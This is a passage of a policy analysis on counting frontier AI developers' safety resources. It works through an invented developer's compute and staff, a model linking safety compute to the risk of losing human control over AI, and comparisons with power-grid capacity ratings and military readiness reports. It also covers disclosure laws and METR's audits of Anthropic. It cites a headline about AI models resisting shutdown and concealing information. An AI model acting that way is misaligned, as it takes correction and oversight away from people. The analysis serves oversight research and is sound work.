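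Whitfill and Wu then tried a version that counts experiments instead of raw compute. As a company's models grow, an experiment close to the size of its best model needs more chips, so they divided research compute by the compute used for training. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which the minimum rule holds.

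Neither estimate is strong evidence. There were only 27 yearly observations, and none included direct figures for research compute. The two economists instead assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed. The data also cover these companies' work in general, and safety research may be different.

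Other work makes assumptions that lie between these results. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) sets the elasticity between compute and scientists at 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) suggests that compute for experiments could be a strong complement to research labour, but it cites Whitfill and Wu for this, so it isn't independent support.

For the invented developer, the choice matters less than the gap between 2.58 and zero suggests. If C is the number of FTEs that compute supports, L the number of FTEs available and σ the elasticity, a standard formula that gives both resources equal weight is:

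output = (0.5 × Cʳ + 0.5 × Lʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

At σ = 1, this becomes the square root of C × L. With C = 108 and L = 158, the results are:

| Elasticity | Output, as the number of fully equipped FTEs |
|---|---|
| 0 (minimum rule) | 108 |
| 0.5 | 128 |
| 1 | 131 |
| 2.58 | 132 |

The 50 FTEs without enough chips add nothing under the strict rule and the equivalent of 20 to 24 fully equipped colleagues under the others. The rules would differ more if compute and staff were further out of balance. The strict rule is probably more accurate for experiments on a company's newest models, because careful planning can't make a large model fit on a few chips, but it is too pessimistic for studies of small models.

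### Carrying the uncertainty

The figure of 2,160 accelerators comes from multiplying the announced 10 percent of research compute by four uncertain percentages. An outsider might know each of these four only within a range. All the figures below are invented.

| Invented input | Central value | Range | Accelerators if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute as a share of the fleet | 60 percent | 50 to 70 | 1,800 to 2,520 |
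| Non-monitoring work as a share of safety compute | 50 percent | 30 to 70 | 1,296 to 3,024 |
| Hours granted | 80 percent | 60 to 90 | 1,620 to 2,430 |
| Granted hours that survive failures | 90 percent | 85 to 95 | 2,040 to 2,280 |

Taking all the lowest values together, and then all the highest, gives the extremes:

- 100,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.85 = 765 accelerators
- 100,000 × 0.10 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = about 4,190 accelerators

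If every range is right, the true number lies between these limits. It is unlikely to be near either one, because all four inputs would have to be near their worst or best values at once. If the inputs are independent and every value in a range is equally likely, the chance that all four fall in the lowest tenth of their ranges is one in 10,000.

A simulation takes this into account by picking a random value for each input, multiplying the values, and repeating the calculation thousands of times. With the ranges above, 90 percent of the results lie between about 1,200 and 3,000 accelerators. The average is about 2,025, slightly below the central estimate, because the range for hours granted extends further below 80 percent than above it.

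This narrower range depends on the inputs being independent, but a shared cause can easily move several of them together. Before a product launch, for example, a company may move chips from research to customers, monitor more running models and let urgent jobs pre-empt the safety team's experiments, which would lower three of the four inputs at once. If all four were perfectly correlated, nine results in ten would lie between about 860 and 3,920, a range almost as wide as that between the extremes.

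The real link is probably weaker than that, and some inputs move in opposite directions. If a safety team gets much the same number of chips whatever its allocation, a larger allocation comes with a lower grant rate, and the two changes partly cancel out. An estimator who doesn't know how the inputs are related should report both ranges. Running the simulation more times makes a range more precise but doesn't correct it if the assumed relationship is wrong.

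### The input most worth checking

Of the four inputs, the split between monitoring and other safety work accounts for the most variance in the simulation, about 70 percent. Losses from failures account for just over 1 percent. If the developer showed that exactly half of its safety compute went to monitoring, the range containing 90 percent of results would narrow to about 1,500 to 2,600, while an exact figure for losses from failures would hardly change the range.

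The split is also fairly easy for a company to check. In the compute logs that Dean and Larsen propose, monitoring is a separate type of work, so an auditor could add up its hours. Someone would still have to check that staff label the jobs honestly.

Even the most uncertain input doesn't always affect a decision. To choose between hiring people and adding chips, the invented developer only needs to know which resource limits its work. At 20 accelerators per FTE, the simulated range of 1,200 to 3,000 accelerators supports 60 to 150 FTEs, fewer than the 158 available. Staff would be the limit in only about 3 percent of the simulated cases, so the advice to add chips holds even though the number of chips is very uncertain.

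That advice is much more sensitive to the assumption of 20 accelerators per FTE. Compute and staff balance at 2,160 ÷ 158, or about 14 accelerators per FTE. If researchers need only ten each, compute supports 216 FTEs and staff become the binding constraint. The developer should check this ratio before spending money on either compute or staff.

Records of past projects may understate the ratio, because a team short of chips chooses projects that need few of them. Asking researchers which experiments they gave up, and how many chips those would have needed, should give a better figure.

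### What more capacity buys

Adding more of one resource increases research only until another runs short. If the hypothetical developer doubled its usable accelerators to 4,320, it would have enough for 216 FTEs, but it has only 158. Research would grow by 46 percent, from 108 to 158 fully equipped FTEs, and more than 1,000 accelerators would be left over.

Danger also doesn't fall in proportion to the amount of safety research. Gan's model from November 2026 tries to connect safety research to the danger of permanently losing human control over AI. In its main scenario, a frontier lab takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. At full speed, safety research gets 5 percent of compute.

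The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. It rises as models become more capable, and safety knowledge reduces it:

hazard = danger from the models' capability and its growth × e^(−knowledge)

Knowledge grows by 0.0861 × y each month, where y depends on the share of compute that goes to safety research:

y = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 0.05)

At a 5 percent share, y is 1. After 18 months, knowledge reaches 1.55, and the hazard is about a fifth of what it would be without that knowledge. The first 0.5 in the formula stands for learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as lessons from models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the share to 10 percent raises y to only about 1.21. Safety knowledge then grows about a fifth faster, and after 18 months the hazard is 27 percent lower than with a 5 percent share.

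In this model, how fast the team learns depends on its share of compute, not the amount. A team with a constant 5 percent share has eight times as many accelerators by the end of the 18 months but learns no faster. This assumption would make sense if safety experiments had to grow along with the models, much as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. It is less convincing for work on small models, where extra accelerators allow more experiments.

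Gan's result depends heavily on how compute is assumed to affect the speed of learning. In a version where the part of learning that uses compute speeds up with the square root of total compute, the probability of catastrophe fell from 75 percent to 59 percent, with the same 5 percent for safety.

### Main results of the model

Gan then asks how much a regulator could reduce the danger by moving compute to safety without costing customers more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months. The table shows the results when customers give up all the extra compute. The two right-hand columns use different assumptions about the danger at full speed.

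| Allocation | Safety share | Catastrophe, high-risk case | Catastrophe, lower-risk case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5 percent | 75 percent | 25 percent |
| Constant extra safety compute | 14.8 percent | 57.7 percent | 16.3 percent |
| Most extra safety compute early on | Over a third at first, later 5 percent | 51.0 percent | 13.8 percent |

Safety compute is more useful early because the knowledge it produces reduces the hazard in every remaining month. Customers also lose less when compute goes to safety early, because the company then has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them. A safety team therefore has reason to prefer chips now to a promise of more chips in the final year.

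The extra compute could also come from capability research. This delays dangerous models and gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research would eventually free up. Halving capability research's share postpones the end of the period by only 4.1 months, because research speed depends on the square root of compute and the company's total compute keeps growing.

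Which source involves the smaller sacrifice depends mostly on what happens to those chips afterwards. With the 11.5 percent limit, taking compute from customers is the smaller sacrifice if they can use more than 63.5 percent of all compute once the period ends. If they can use less than that, some of the extra safety compute should come from capability research.

But this threshold depends on the assumptions. If capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute instead of 50, taking compute from it sacrifices less than taking it from customers, however much customers can use. Gan compares this with the at least 73 percent of Anthropic's spending that goes to everything except paying customers, and concludes that the company should free up compute for extra safety work by slowing capability research. Not all of the 73 percent is research, though, so the research share could be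 below 64 percent.

### Why the results are scenarios

Gan describes the probabilities as conditional on assumed risk judgements. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The rate of learning comes from assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 40 percent. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

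If safety research is less productive, extra compute helps much less. In one set of tests, Gan kept the underlying danger the same, reduced the productivity of safety research and gave safety a constant 14.5 percent of compute.

| Productivity of safety research | Catastrophe with a 5 percent share | Catastrophe with a 14.5 percent share | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the main scenario | 75.0 percent | 58.1 percent | 17 |
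| Half | 93.5 percent | 88.4 percent | 5 |
| A quarter | 97.9 percent | 96.8 percent | 1 |

Part of the drop occurs because a probability close to 100 percent changes little even when the hazard falls noticeably. Still, a board that expected a 17-point reduction could see almost no reduction if its safety research were a quarter as productive as it had assumed.

The model also leaves out staff and testing windows. In the model, a safety team always learns faster when its compute share doubles, but a team with no spare researchers would gain little. The results are therefore most relevant to a team that is short of chips, like the invented developer's, and only until staff limits its work more than chips do.

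### If only part of the share is effective

The hypothetical developer's 2,160 usable accelerators are 36 percent of the 6,000 in its broad safety allocation. Some of the others run useful monitoring, but Gan's formula treats the whole safety share as research compute. If only part of that share is effective, the effect depends on which compute has the losses.

Suppose the original 5 percent of compute is fully effective, and the company takes another five percentage points from customers. Applying the model's equations to the effective share gives these results for the 75 percent scenario:

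| Part of the extra compute that is effective | Effective safety share | Gain in learning speed | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 percent | 21 percent | 65 percent |
| Half | 7.5 percent | 11 percent | 70 percent |
| 36 percent, as for the invented developer | 6.8 percent | 8 percent | 71 percent |
| None | 5 percent | 0 | 75 percent |

Customers lose about 5.7 percent of their services in every row, because they give up the same number of chips whether or not safety researchers can use them. In the third row, that loss reduces the danger by less than half as much as one would expect from the announced 10 percent.

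The original 5 percent may also be only 36 percent effective. If the model's rate of learning is for fully usable chips, y falls to 0.8, safety knowledge grows a fifth more slowly, and the probability of catastrophe at full speed rises from 75 to about 84 percent.

If the rate of learning already reflects ordinary losses, deducting them again would count them twice. In that case, doubling the nominal share would also double the effective share, and learning would still speed up by about a fifth. Anyone using the model with a real company's figures therefore has to decide whether the model's 5 percent means allocated or usable compute.

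## AI resource reporting compared with capacity accounting in electricity and defence

No rule requires the hypothetical developer to make the deductions that reduced its announced 10 percent of compute to 2,160 usable accelerators. Power plant owners and military commanders must make similar deductions when they report capacity. In both fields, people rely on the reported capacity in an emergency, when it is too late to discover that some of it is unavailable.

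### How power plants earn a rating

PJM Interconnection runs the electricity grid and wholesale power market in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, DC. It buys electricity as people use it, and it also pays power plants for promising to be available during a given year. Paying for a plant's full size, its installed capacity, would reward plants that often break down. For many years PJM therefore paid most of them for their unforced capacity:

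unforced capacity = installed capacity × (1 − forced-outage rate)

The forced-outage rate is the share of time that a plant is broken down when the grid needs it. A 100-megawatt (MW) plant with a rate of 6 percent counts as 94 MW. Owners log outages in a standard format, so the rate means the same thing for every plant. Planned maintenance isn't a forced outage, because owners schedule it with the grid operator, PJM, for months when demand is low.

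The 0.94 is a derating factor averaged over the year, so it works well only if plants break down at different times. In December 2022, during Winter Storm Elliott, nearly a quarter of PJM's generating capacity failed at once. Most of the failed plants burned gas. The cold froze equipment and cut fuel supplies while also raising demand for heating.

Since the 2025–26 delivery year, PJM has rated every type of plant by how much it helps when supply is short. The measure is called effective load-carrying capability (ELCC), and PJM works it out by simulation:

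1. Simulate the grid under many combinations of weather, demand and breakdowns, and add up the demand that it fails to meet.
2. Add a small amount of imaginary capacity that never fails, and note how much the unmet demand falls.
3. Add the same amount of a real type of plant instead, and note the fall again.
4. Divide the second fall by the first.

In a hypothetical example, 100 MW of perfect capacity cuts unmet demand by 200 megawatt-hours a year, and 100 MW of gas plants cuts it by 158. The gas plants' rating is 158 ÷ 200, or 79 percent, so they count as 79 MW.

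For its first auction under this method, PJM rated nuclear plants at 95 percent, coal at 84, efficient gas plants at 79, onshore wind at 35 and fixed solar panels at 9. Solar panels rate low because most of the hours at risk of a power shortage in PJM's simulations are on winter mornings and evenings. PJM then adjusts each plant's rating based on its own record.

Owners also have to test their plants' output and pay a charge if it falls short of the capacity they sold. In an emergency, PJM compares each plant's output with its obligation every five minutes. The penalty at the time of Elliott was roughly $3,000 per missing megawatt-hour. A plant that owed 94 MW and produced 50 MW for two hours would have paid about $264,000, ignoring an adjustment for how much of the total capacity the grid needed. The money goes to plants that produced more than they owed. PJM doesn't penalise shortfalls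 caused by approved maintenance or by its own instructions not to run.

PJM charged generator owners about $1.8 billion for failures during Winter Storm Elliott. The owners disputed the charges, and a settlement cut them to about $1.25 billion. The largest penalties can therefore be hard to collect even when definitions are clear and output is metered.

The most useful lesson for AI safety is that timing matters. A safety team's access to chips can drop just before a release, and an annual average would not show that drop, just as the 6 percent outage rate did not reflect outages during the cold.

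### Readiness ratings in the US military

US military units report regularly on whether they could carry out the wartime missions they were designed for. Each unit gets separate ratings, from 1 (best) to 4, for its personnel, its supply of equipment, the condition of that equipment, and its training. For personnel, a unit needs at least 90 percent of its required strength for a 1, 80 percent for a 2 and 70 percent for a 3. It must also have enough people with the right skills and rank.

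A unit's overall rating is normally the worst of its individual ratings. A battalion rated 1 for personnel, 1 for equipment, 3 for the condition of its vehicles and 2 for training is rated 3 overall. This is a coarser form of the binding-constraint rule, and it means that a full roster can't make up for broken vehicles in the overall rating. A fifth level covers units temporarily out of action for a planned reason, such as a change of equipment.

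Commanders can raise or lower the overall rating if they think the calculation is wrong, but they have to explain why. The separate ratings stay in the report, so a superior can see both the calculated result and the commander's judgement. A commander might raise the rating of a unit that has lost a few specialists its next mission doesn't require, or lower the rating of one that looks complete on paper but whose officers barely know each other. But a good rating may help the commander's career, which gives them a reason to inflate it.

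The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, has criticised readiness reporting for decades. It has said that the ratings describe a unit at only one moment and give little warning of decline, rely heavily on commanders' judgement, and use bands so broad that they hide changes. For example, a unit that falls from 89 to 80 percent of its personnel keeps the same rating.

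The Gulf War showed that the training ratings in particular were unreliable. These used to depend on the commander's estimate of how many more days of training the unit needed. The GAO found that three National Guard brigades called up for the war had expected to need about 40 days. One of them, the 48th Infantry Brigade from Georgia, took about three months, and the Army certified it on the day the fighting stopped. The brigades had most of their people and equipment, but badly misjudged how long they needed to prepare. Companies that transfer engineers to safety research could easily misjudge how long those engineers need to get up to speed.

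The ratings are classified. Congress and the GAO can see them, and the public gets only general descriptions.

### What AI developers have to report

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the closest thing AI developers have to a rule about safety resources. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta refused. Signatories promise to give the people who manage severe risks enough staff, money and compute. Their evaluation teams should have enough compute for long, parallel and repeated runs, and the code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for an evaluation.

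The invented developer's four weeks would match those 20 days, although only ten of its days are effective. The code also largely lets the company judge what is "adequate". Signatories describe their evaluations in reports to the EU's AI Office, but they don't have to publish accelerator or staff numbers. However, under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

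California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally, and to tell the public how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. It doesn't require any figure for safety compute, staff or testing time. Because the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risks, publishing an inflated figure might expose a developer to legal risk, while publishing none would not.

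The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026, based on the $16.3 billion in revenue given in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

Securities law sets much stricter requirements for financial reporting. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains that Anthropic's financial statements for 30 June would generally have become stale on 13 November, so the company needed newer ones for its share offering. Anthropic had left a table of contractual obligations blank through five confidential amendments and the public filing of 26 October, then gave the total as $895.4 billion in its amendment of 2 November. Safety figures have no such expiry date,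 so a company can keep quoting a share of compute from one week in July indefinitely.

Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’*, relying on Reuters' reading of the draft prospectus, reports that Anthropic didn't disclose how much it spent on AI research, so an investor couldn't use the draft to work out safety's share. The cost figures that The Indian Express took from the public version combine compute and infrastructure and don't list safety separately. The missing amount matters more because Anthropic warned investors in the draft that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. Business Today used the 6 percent figure from July in its place, but gave the wrong denominator.

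Voluntary surveys can cover more than companies must disclose by law. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, sends AI companies a questionnaire for its AI Safety Index and grades their practices. Companies can refuse to answer, and several have. The answers they do give are unaudited, so an estimator should treat any resource figure from such a survey as nominal.

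### The GovAI metrics

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, proposed 14 metrics to track how far AI is automating AI research. Four of them cover the resources in this estimate.

A company would measure researchers' time by installing software that classifies what is on their screens by activity, such as writing code, designing experiments or checking an AI's work. The company would report the mean and median share of time spent on each activity. This avoids the memory errors in time surveys, but it misses time spent thinking away from the screen, such as on the way home. Many employees would also dislike the monitoring.

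The headcount metric counts AI researchers by team and seniority and leaves out staff who build products on top of existing models. For compute, companies would report how much goes to each stage of training, to evaluation, to experiments, to AI that staff use internally and to customers. A classifier could label each job when someone submits it to the cluster. The fourth metric is a ratio:

capital share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

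| Metric | Feasibility, according to Chan and colleagues | Commercial sensitivity, according to Chan and colleagues | What a safety estimate would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Moderate | Low to moderate | Whether each activity served safety |
| Headcount by team | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Time spent on safety, and ramp-up |
| Compute by use | Moderate to high | High | A separate category for safety research |
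| Capital share | High | Moderate | The split between safety and other research |

As the last column shows, little would have to change. Chan and colleagues designed the metrics to track automation, so they count a researcher's debugging the same way whether the code trains a stronger model or tests a model for deception. If companies also recorded whether each computing job and staff hour was for safety work, the same systems would produce most of the figures that we had to guess for this estimate.

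Companies already have much of the data. According to Chan and colleagues, they probably track compute meticulously to control costs, and their personnel departments know who works on which team. Separating compute costs from wages is ordinary accounting. The harder problem is that companies organise their research differently and would sort the same work into different categories. The electricity industry had the same problem and solved it with a standard form for outages.

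### A minimum share of compute for safety

Reporting shows outsiders what a company does but doesn't oblige it to do more. *How to pace the US frontier*, from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests that the US government could require frontier developers to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

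The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capability research. The government would raise the minimum once the rule seemed to produce mostly safety research. A company could also meet the minimum by donating compute to nonprofits that work on AI safety.

A company could get around such a rule by labelling a capability project "safety". AI Futures Project thinks regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because companies know much more about their own work and most projects are probably a mixture. It therefore proposes that companies publish the results of everything they run on the compute reserved for safety, and nearly all the code. A company that used this compute for capability research would fund it alone but share the benefit with its competitors.

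Publication also works a little like a delivery test. If only published workloads count towards the minimum, chips that stand idle or that researchers can't use are excluded. This would fix a large flaw in any minimum that counts allocated compute. But companies could still pad the total with large, pointless experiments, because a rule about quantity doesn't ensure that the research is good.

Publishing everything could make the research worse by leading researchers to study older systems, because a company won't want to use its best models and production code in experiments that reveal how they work. AI Futures Project accepts this trade-off and would let researchers ask outside auditors for permission to withhold particular details. As an alternative, it suggests that auditors check the work privately and estimate how much it also improves AI capabilities.

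The group estimated how its rule would affect capability progress by assuming that safety compute would help capability as much as another 5 percent allocation would, doubling the compute that contributes to stronger models from 5 percent to 10. The assumption is only a guess, but it shows why a safety share shouldn't be read as the amount taken away from capability research.

Even with a legal minimum, whether the invented developer complies can depend on how safety work is defined. Its broad safety allocation is 6 percent of its fleet, which would meet a 5 percent minimum, but its narrow allocation is only 3 percent. To meet the eventual 25 percent minimum, it would need 25,000 accelerators for safety research, more than eight times the 3,000 now in its narrow allocation.

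### What METR could see at Anthropic

No AI developer has let an outside auditor publish a full account of its safety resources. METR's 11-week study at Anthropic was the closest recent attempt to measure a frontier company's research from the inside, so it is a good test of what outsiders can learn when given access.

The published version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is about the speed of research. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), quotes METR's summary of the data it received. Besides compute figures and results from unreleased models, the list includes:

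- headcount, and which staff were responsible for which progress
- the amount spent on running AI agents over time
- surveys in which each team estimated how much AI sped up its work
- about 15 interviews with important staff, which avoided some especially sensitive topics

Anthropic gave METR most of what it asked for but withheld a few items as too sensitive. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR therefore worked largely from data that Anthropic's staff had collected for it.

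Safety resources were not the subject, and the summary doesn't mention safety's share of compute, the number of safety staff or the time available for evaluation. METR may have seen some of these figures, since headcount and team surveys could include safety teams, but Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data, so readers can't tell whether it did. The published conclusions neither confirm nor contradict the 6 percent figure.

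METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. If the central figure is right, a safety team that gets the same amount done each month now completes half as much research for each step in capability, so a developer's safety work could fall behind even if its staff, chips and testing windows stayed the same.

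METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026), METR concluded that the public report understated how much research was speeding up. This is the best evidence here for outside audit, because even a careful reader of the public report would have underestimated the speed-up and could not have known without the private data.

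Readers have to take much of METR's own work on trust, too, because of Anthropic's redactions. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR was allowed to say that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this arrangement is separate from the 11-week study, which began earlier, according to ETV Bharat. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026) reports that METR can publish its assessments without approval, subject to redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design.

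Safety's share of compute isn't on that list, so METR may be free to publish it. But Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave information about compute as an example of what it considers commercially sensitive. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, so it could at least object if Anthropic removed a simple percentage.

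METR is the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. At the lowest, organisations such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, do narrower reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. An estimator should check an evaluator's level before relying on its reports, because an evaluator at the lowest level may have published nothing only because the company refused permission.

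Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. He argues that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and that bank examiners work in larger teams with decades of practice. Anthropic has roughly 880 employees for each of the six.

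Krell is probably right about a complete audit of the company's risks, but checking resource figures is a much smaller job. The scheduler already records how many accelerator-hours each team used. To test the labels, an evaluator could draw 200 jobs marked "safety" at random, with larger jobs more likely to be picked, and spend half an hour on each. This would take one person 100 hours, or two and a half weeks. If 20 of the 200 were capability research, the evaluator could estimate that 10 percent of the safety compute was mislabelled, with a range of roughly 6 to 14 percent.

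Evaluators' independence is harder to arrange. A bank can't dismiss its government examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but does accept access to their models and free use of them. An evaluator that needs a company's goodwill to continue its work may be reluctant to embarrass that company.

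### The three systems compared

| Feature | Electricity (PJM) | US military readiness | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common definitions | Yes, for capacity and outages | Yes, for people, equipment and training | No; each company defines safety work itself |
| Deductions for losses | Yes, by simulating shortages | Partly; missing people and broken equipment lower the rating | None required |
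| Proof of delivery | Output tests, and metering in emergencies | Exercises and inspections, though real proof comes in war | None required |
| Weakest-component rule | Not needed, since the product is a single quantity | Yes, but the commander can change the result | None |
| Restatement after reassignment | Ratings change as plants' records change, and owners must replace capacity they can't supply | Units must report a changed overall rating promptly, normally within 24 hours | None required |
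| Outside audit | An independent market monitor and the federal regulator | The GAO, working for Congress | By invitation, with limits on publication |
| Penalties | Large charges for missing output | No fines, but careers suffer, and a knowingly false report is an offence | Fines for breaking transparency laws, none for missing an announced resource |

AI companies volunteer figures, and the EU code asks for adequate resources, but the parts of AI reporting aren't linked as they are in electricity. An operator that sells 94 MW of capacity has to use a standard definition, prove the amount and pay if it isn't available, while an AI developer that announces 10 percent for safety work doesn't have to do any of these.

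Electricity capacity accounting is the better model for compute, which a company can meter every hour. A safety programme as a whole is more like military readiness, because it has several different parts and one of them can hold back the rest. Neither model would work well if copied entirely. PJM has a single buyer that pays for capacity and can withhold payment, but nobody buys safety research from OpenAI in that way.

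### Objections to stricter accounting

AI companies can reasonably say that their compute figures are trade secrets. Chan and colleagues agree that the figures are highly sensitive, since they show a company's size relative to competitors and how productive its research is. But the share of compute used for safety reveals much less than the amount. Anthropic published its share, 6 percent, without disclosing how many accelerators it had. Military ratings are even more sensitive than compute figures, but they are still collected and given to Congress and its auditors in secret.

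Chan and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, with companies reporting compute use and capital share to government in confidence. The government might then publish totals for the whole industry. Totals protect companies' secrets well, but they also hide which companies have cut their safety share. If five companies of equal size each put 6 percent into safety and one of them halves its share, the average falls to 5.4 percent, just as it would if all five cut their share by a tenth. Confidential reporting would therefore have little effect unless someone in government looked at each company's figures.

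Relabelling is a more serious problem than secrecy because the incentive to relabel grows as the figure becomes more important. A company gains little by mislabelling jobs while safety compute is only a talking point, but every mislabelled accelerator-hour is worth money once there is a legal minimum. Chan and colleagues worry that companies, which would collect most of the data for their metrics, might understate automation to avoid government intervention. They suggest that outside organisations corroborate the results or collect the data. Sampling jobs, as described above, would catch crude relabelling but wouldn't settle honest disagreements about mixed research. Those disagreements are a good reason to publish a "mixed" category instead of forcing every job into one of two.

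Companies also object that their safety work is spread across many teams, as Anthropic did when Olson published a count of its safety staff. In the PJM electricity market, thousands of shops and factories agree to use less power in an emergency, and PJM counts this as capacity even though none of them owns a power plant. It estimates how much power each would normally have used and credits only the reduction. Safety work spread across teams can be counted in a similar way, by including only the extra hours or compute it takes. A company that has not measured those extra hours or compute should get no credit for them, even if it claims they are large.

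The hardest objection to answer is that units of research aren't interchangeable like megawatt-hours, since one clever experiment may be worth more than a year of routine ones. A strict reporting system could make this worse if it rewarded companies for keeping chips busy. Military readiness reporting has the same difficulty, because nobody can measure how well a unit would fight until it does. The armed forces rate people, equipment and training because those are necessary, without claiming that they guarantee victory. Safety resources should be treated the same way, since a research programme needs enough accelerators to run its experiments, but having them doesn't make the research good.

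AI Futures Project would eventually prefer to regulate risk directly. In the last stage of its proposal, independent assessors estimate the risk that each company creates, and the government sets a maximum, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company could meet the limit however it liked, through more safety research or slower progress. Risk is the right target, but the estimates would be subjective and companies would press the assessors for lower ones. The group also expects such a limit to do too little for long-term research, because it rewards keeping the risk low now. Counting resources is cruder but easier to check, so it makes sense to start there while assessors learn to estimate risk.

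### The invented developer under stricter rules

Suppose an auditor applies PJM's approach to the invented developer and looks only at the four weeks before a release. The safety team normally gets 80 percent of its allocated compute, but in those weeks it gets 50 percent because other teams are preparing the launch. It still loses 10 percent of that compute to failures. All figures are invented.

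| Invented developer | Calculation | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Rated on the average for the year | 3,000 × 0.80 × 0.90 | 2,160 |
| Rated on the weeks before a release | 3,000 × 0.50 × 0.90 | 1,350 |

If the developer had promised 2,160 usable accelerators, it would be 810 short for four weeks, a shortfall of about 544,000 accelerator-hours. A fine would do little for the safety team, so a better penalty might be to make the developer give the team the missing hours, perhaps with some added, before it could start its next large training run.

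The auditor then rates compute, staff and evaluation time on the scale the military uses for personnel, with cutoffs at 90, 80 and 70 percent. The compute rating uses the annual figure.

| Invented developer | Needed | Available | Percentage | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 3,160 | 2,160 | 68 | 4 |
| Staff in FTEs | 158 | 158 | 100 | 1 |
| Days for release tests | 14 | 10 | 71 | 3 |
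| Overall | | | | 4 |

The developer can't improve its overall rating by moving more engineers to safety. Using the lower compute figure of 1,350 wouldn't change the rating either, since 43 percent is also a 4. The GAO complained about this kind of loss of detail. With about 700 more usable accelerators, the compute rating would improve to a 1 and the overall rating to a 3. Testing time would then be the weakest part, and the developer could fix that by delaying its release decision by four working days.
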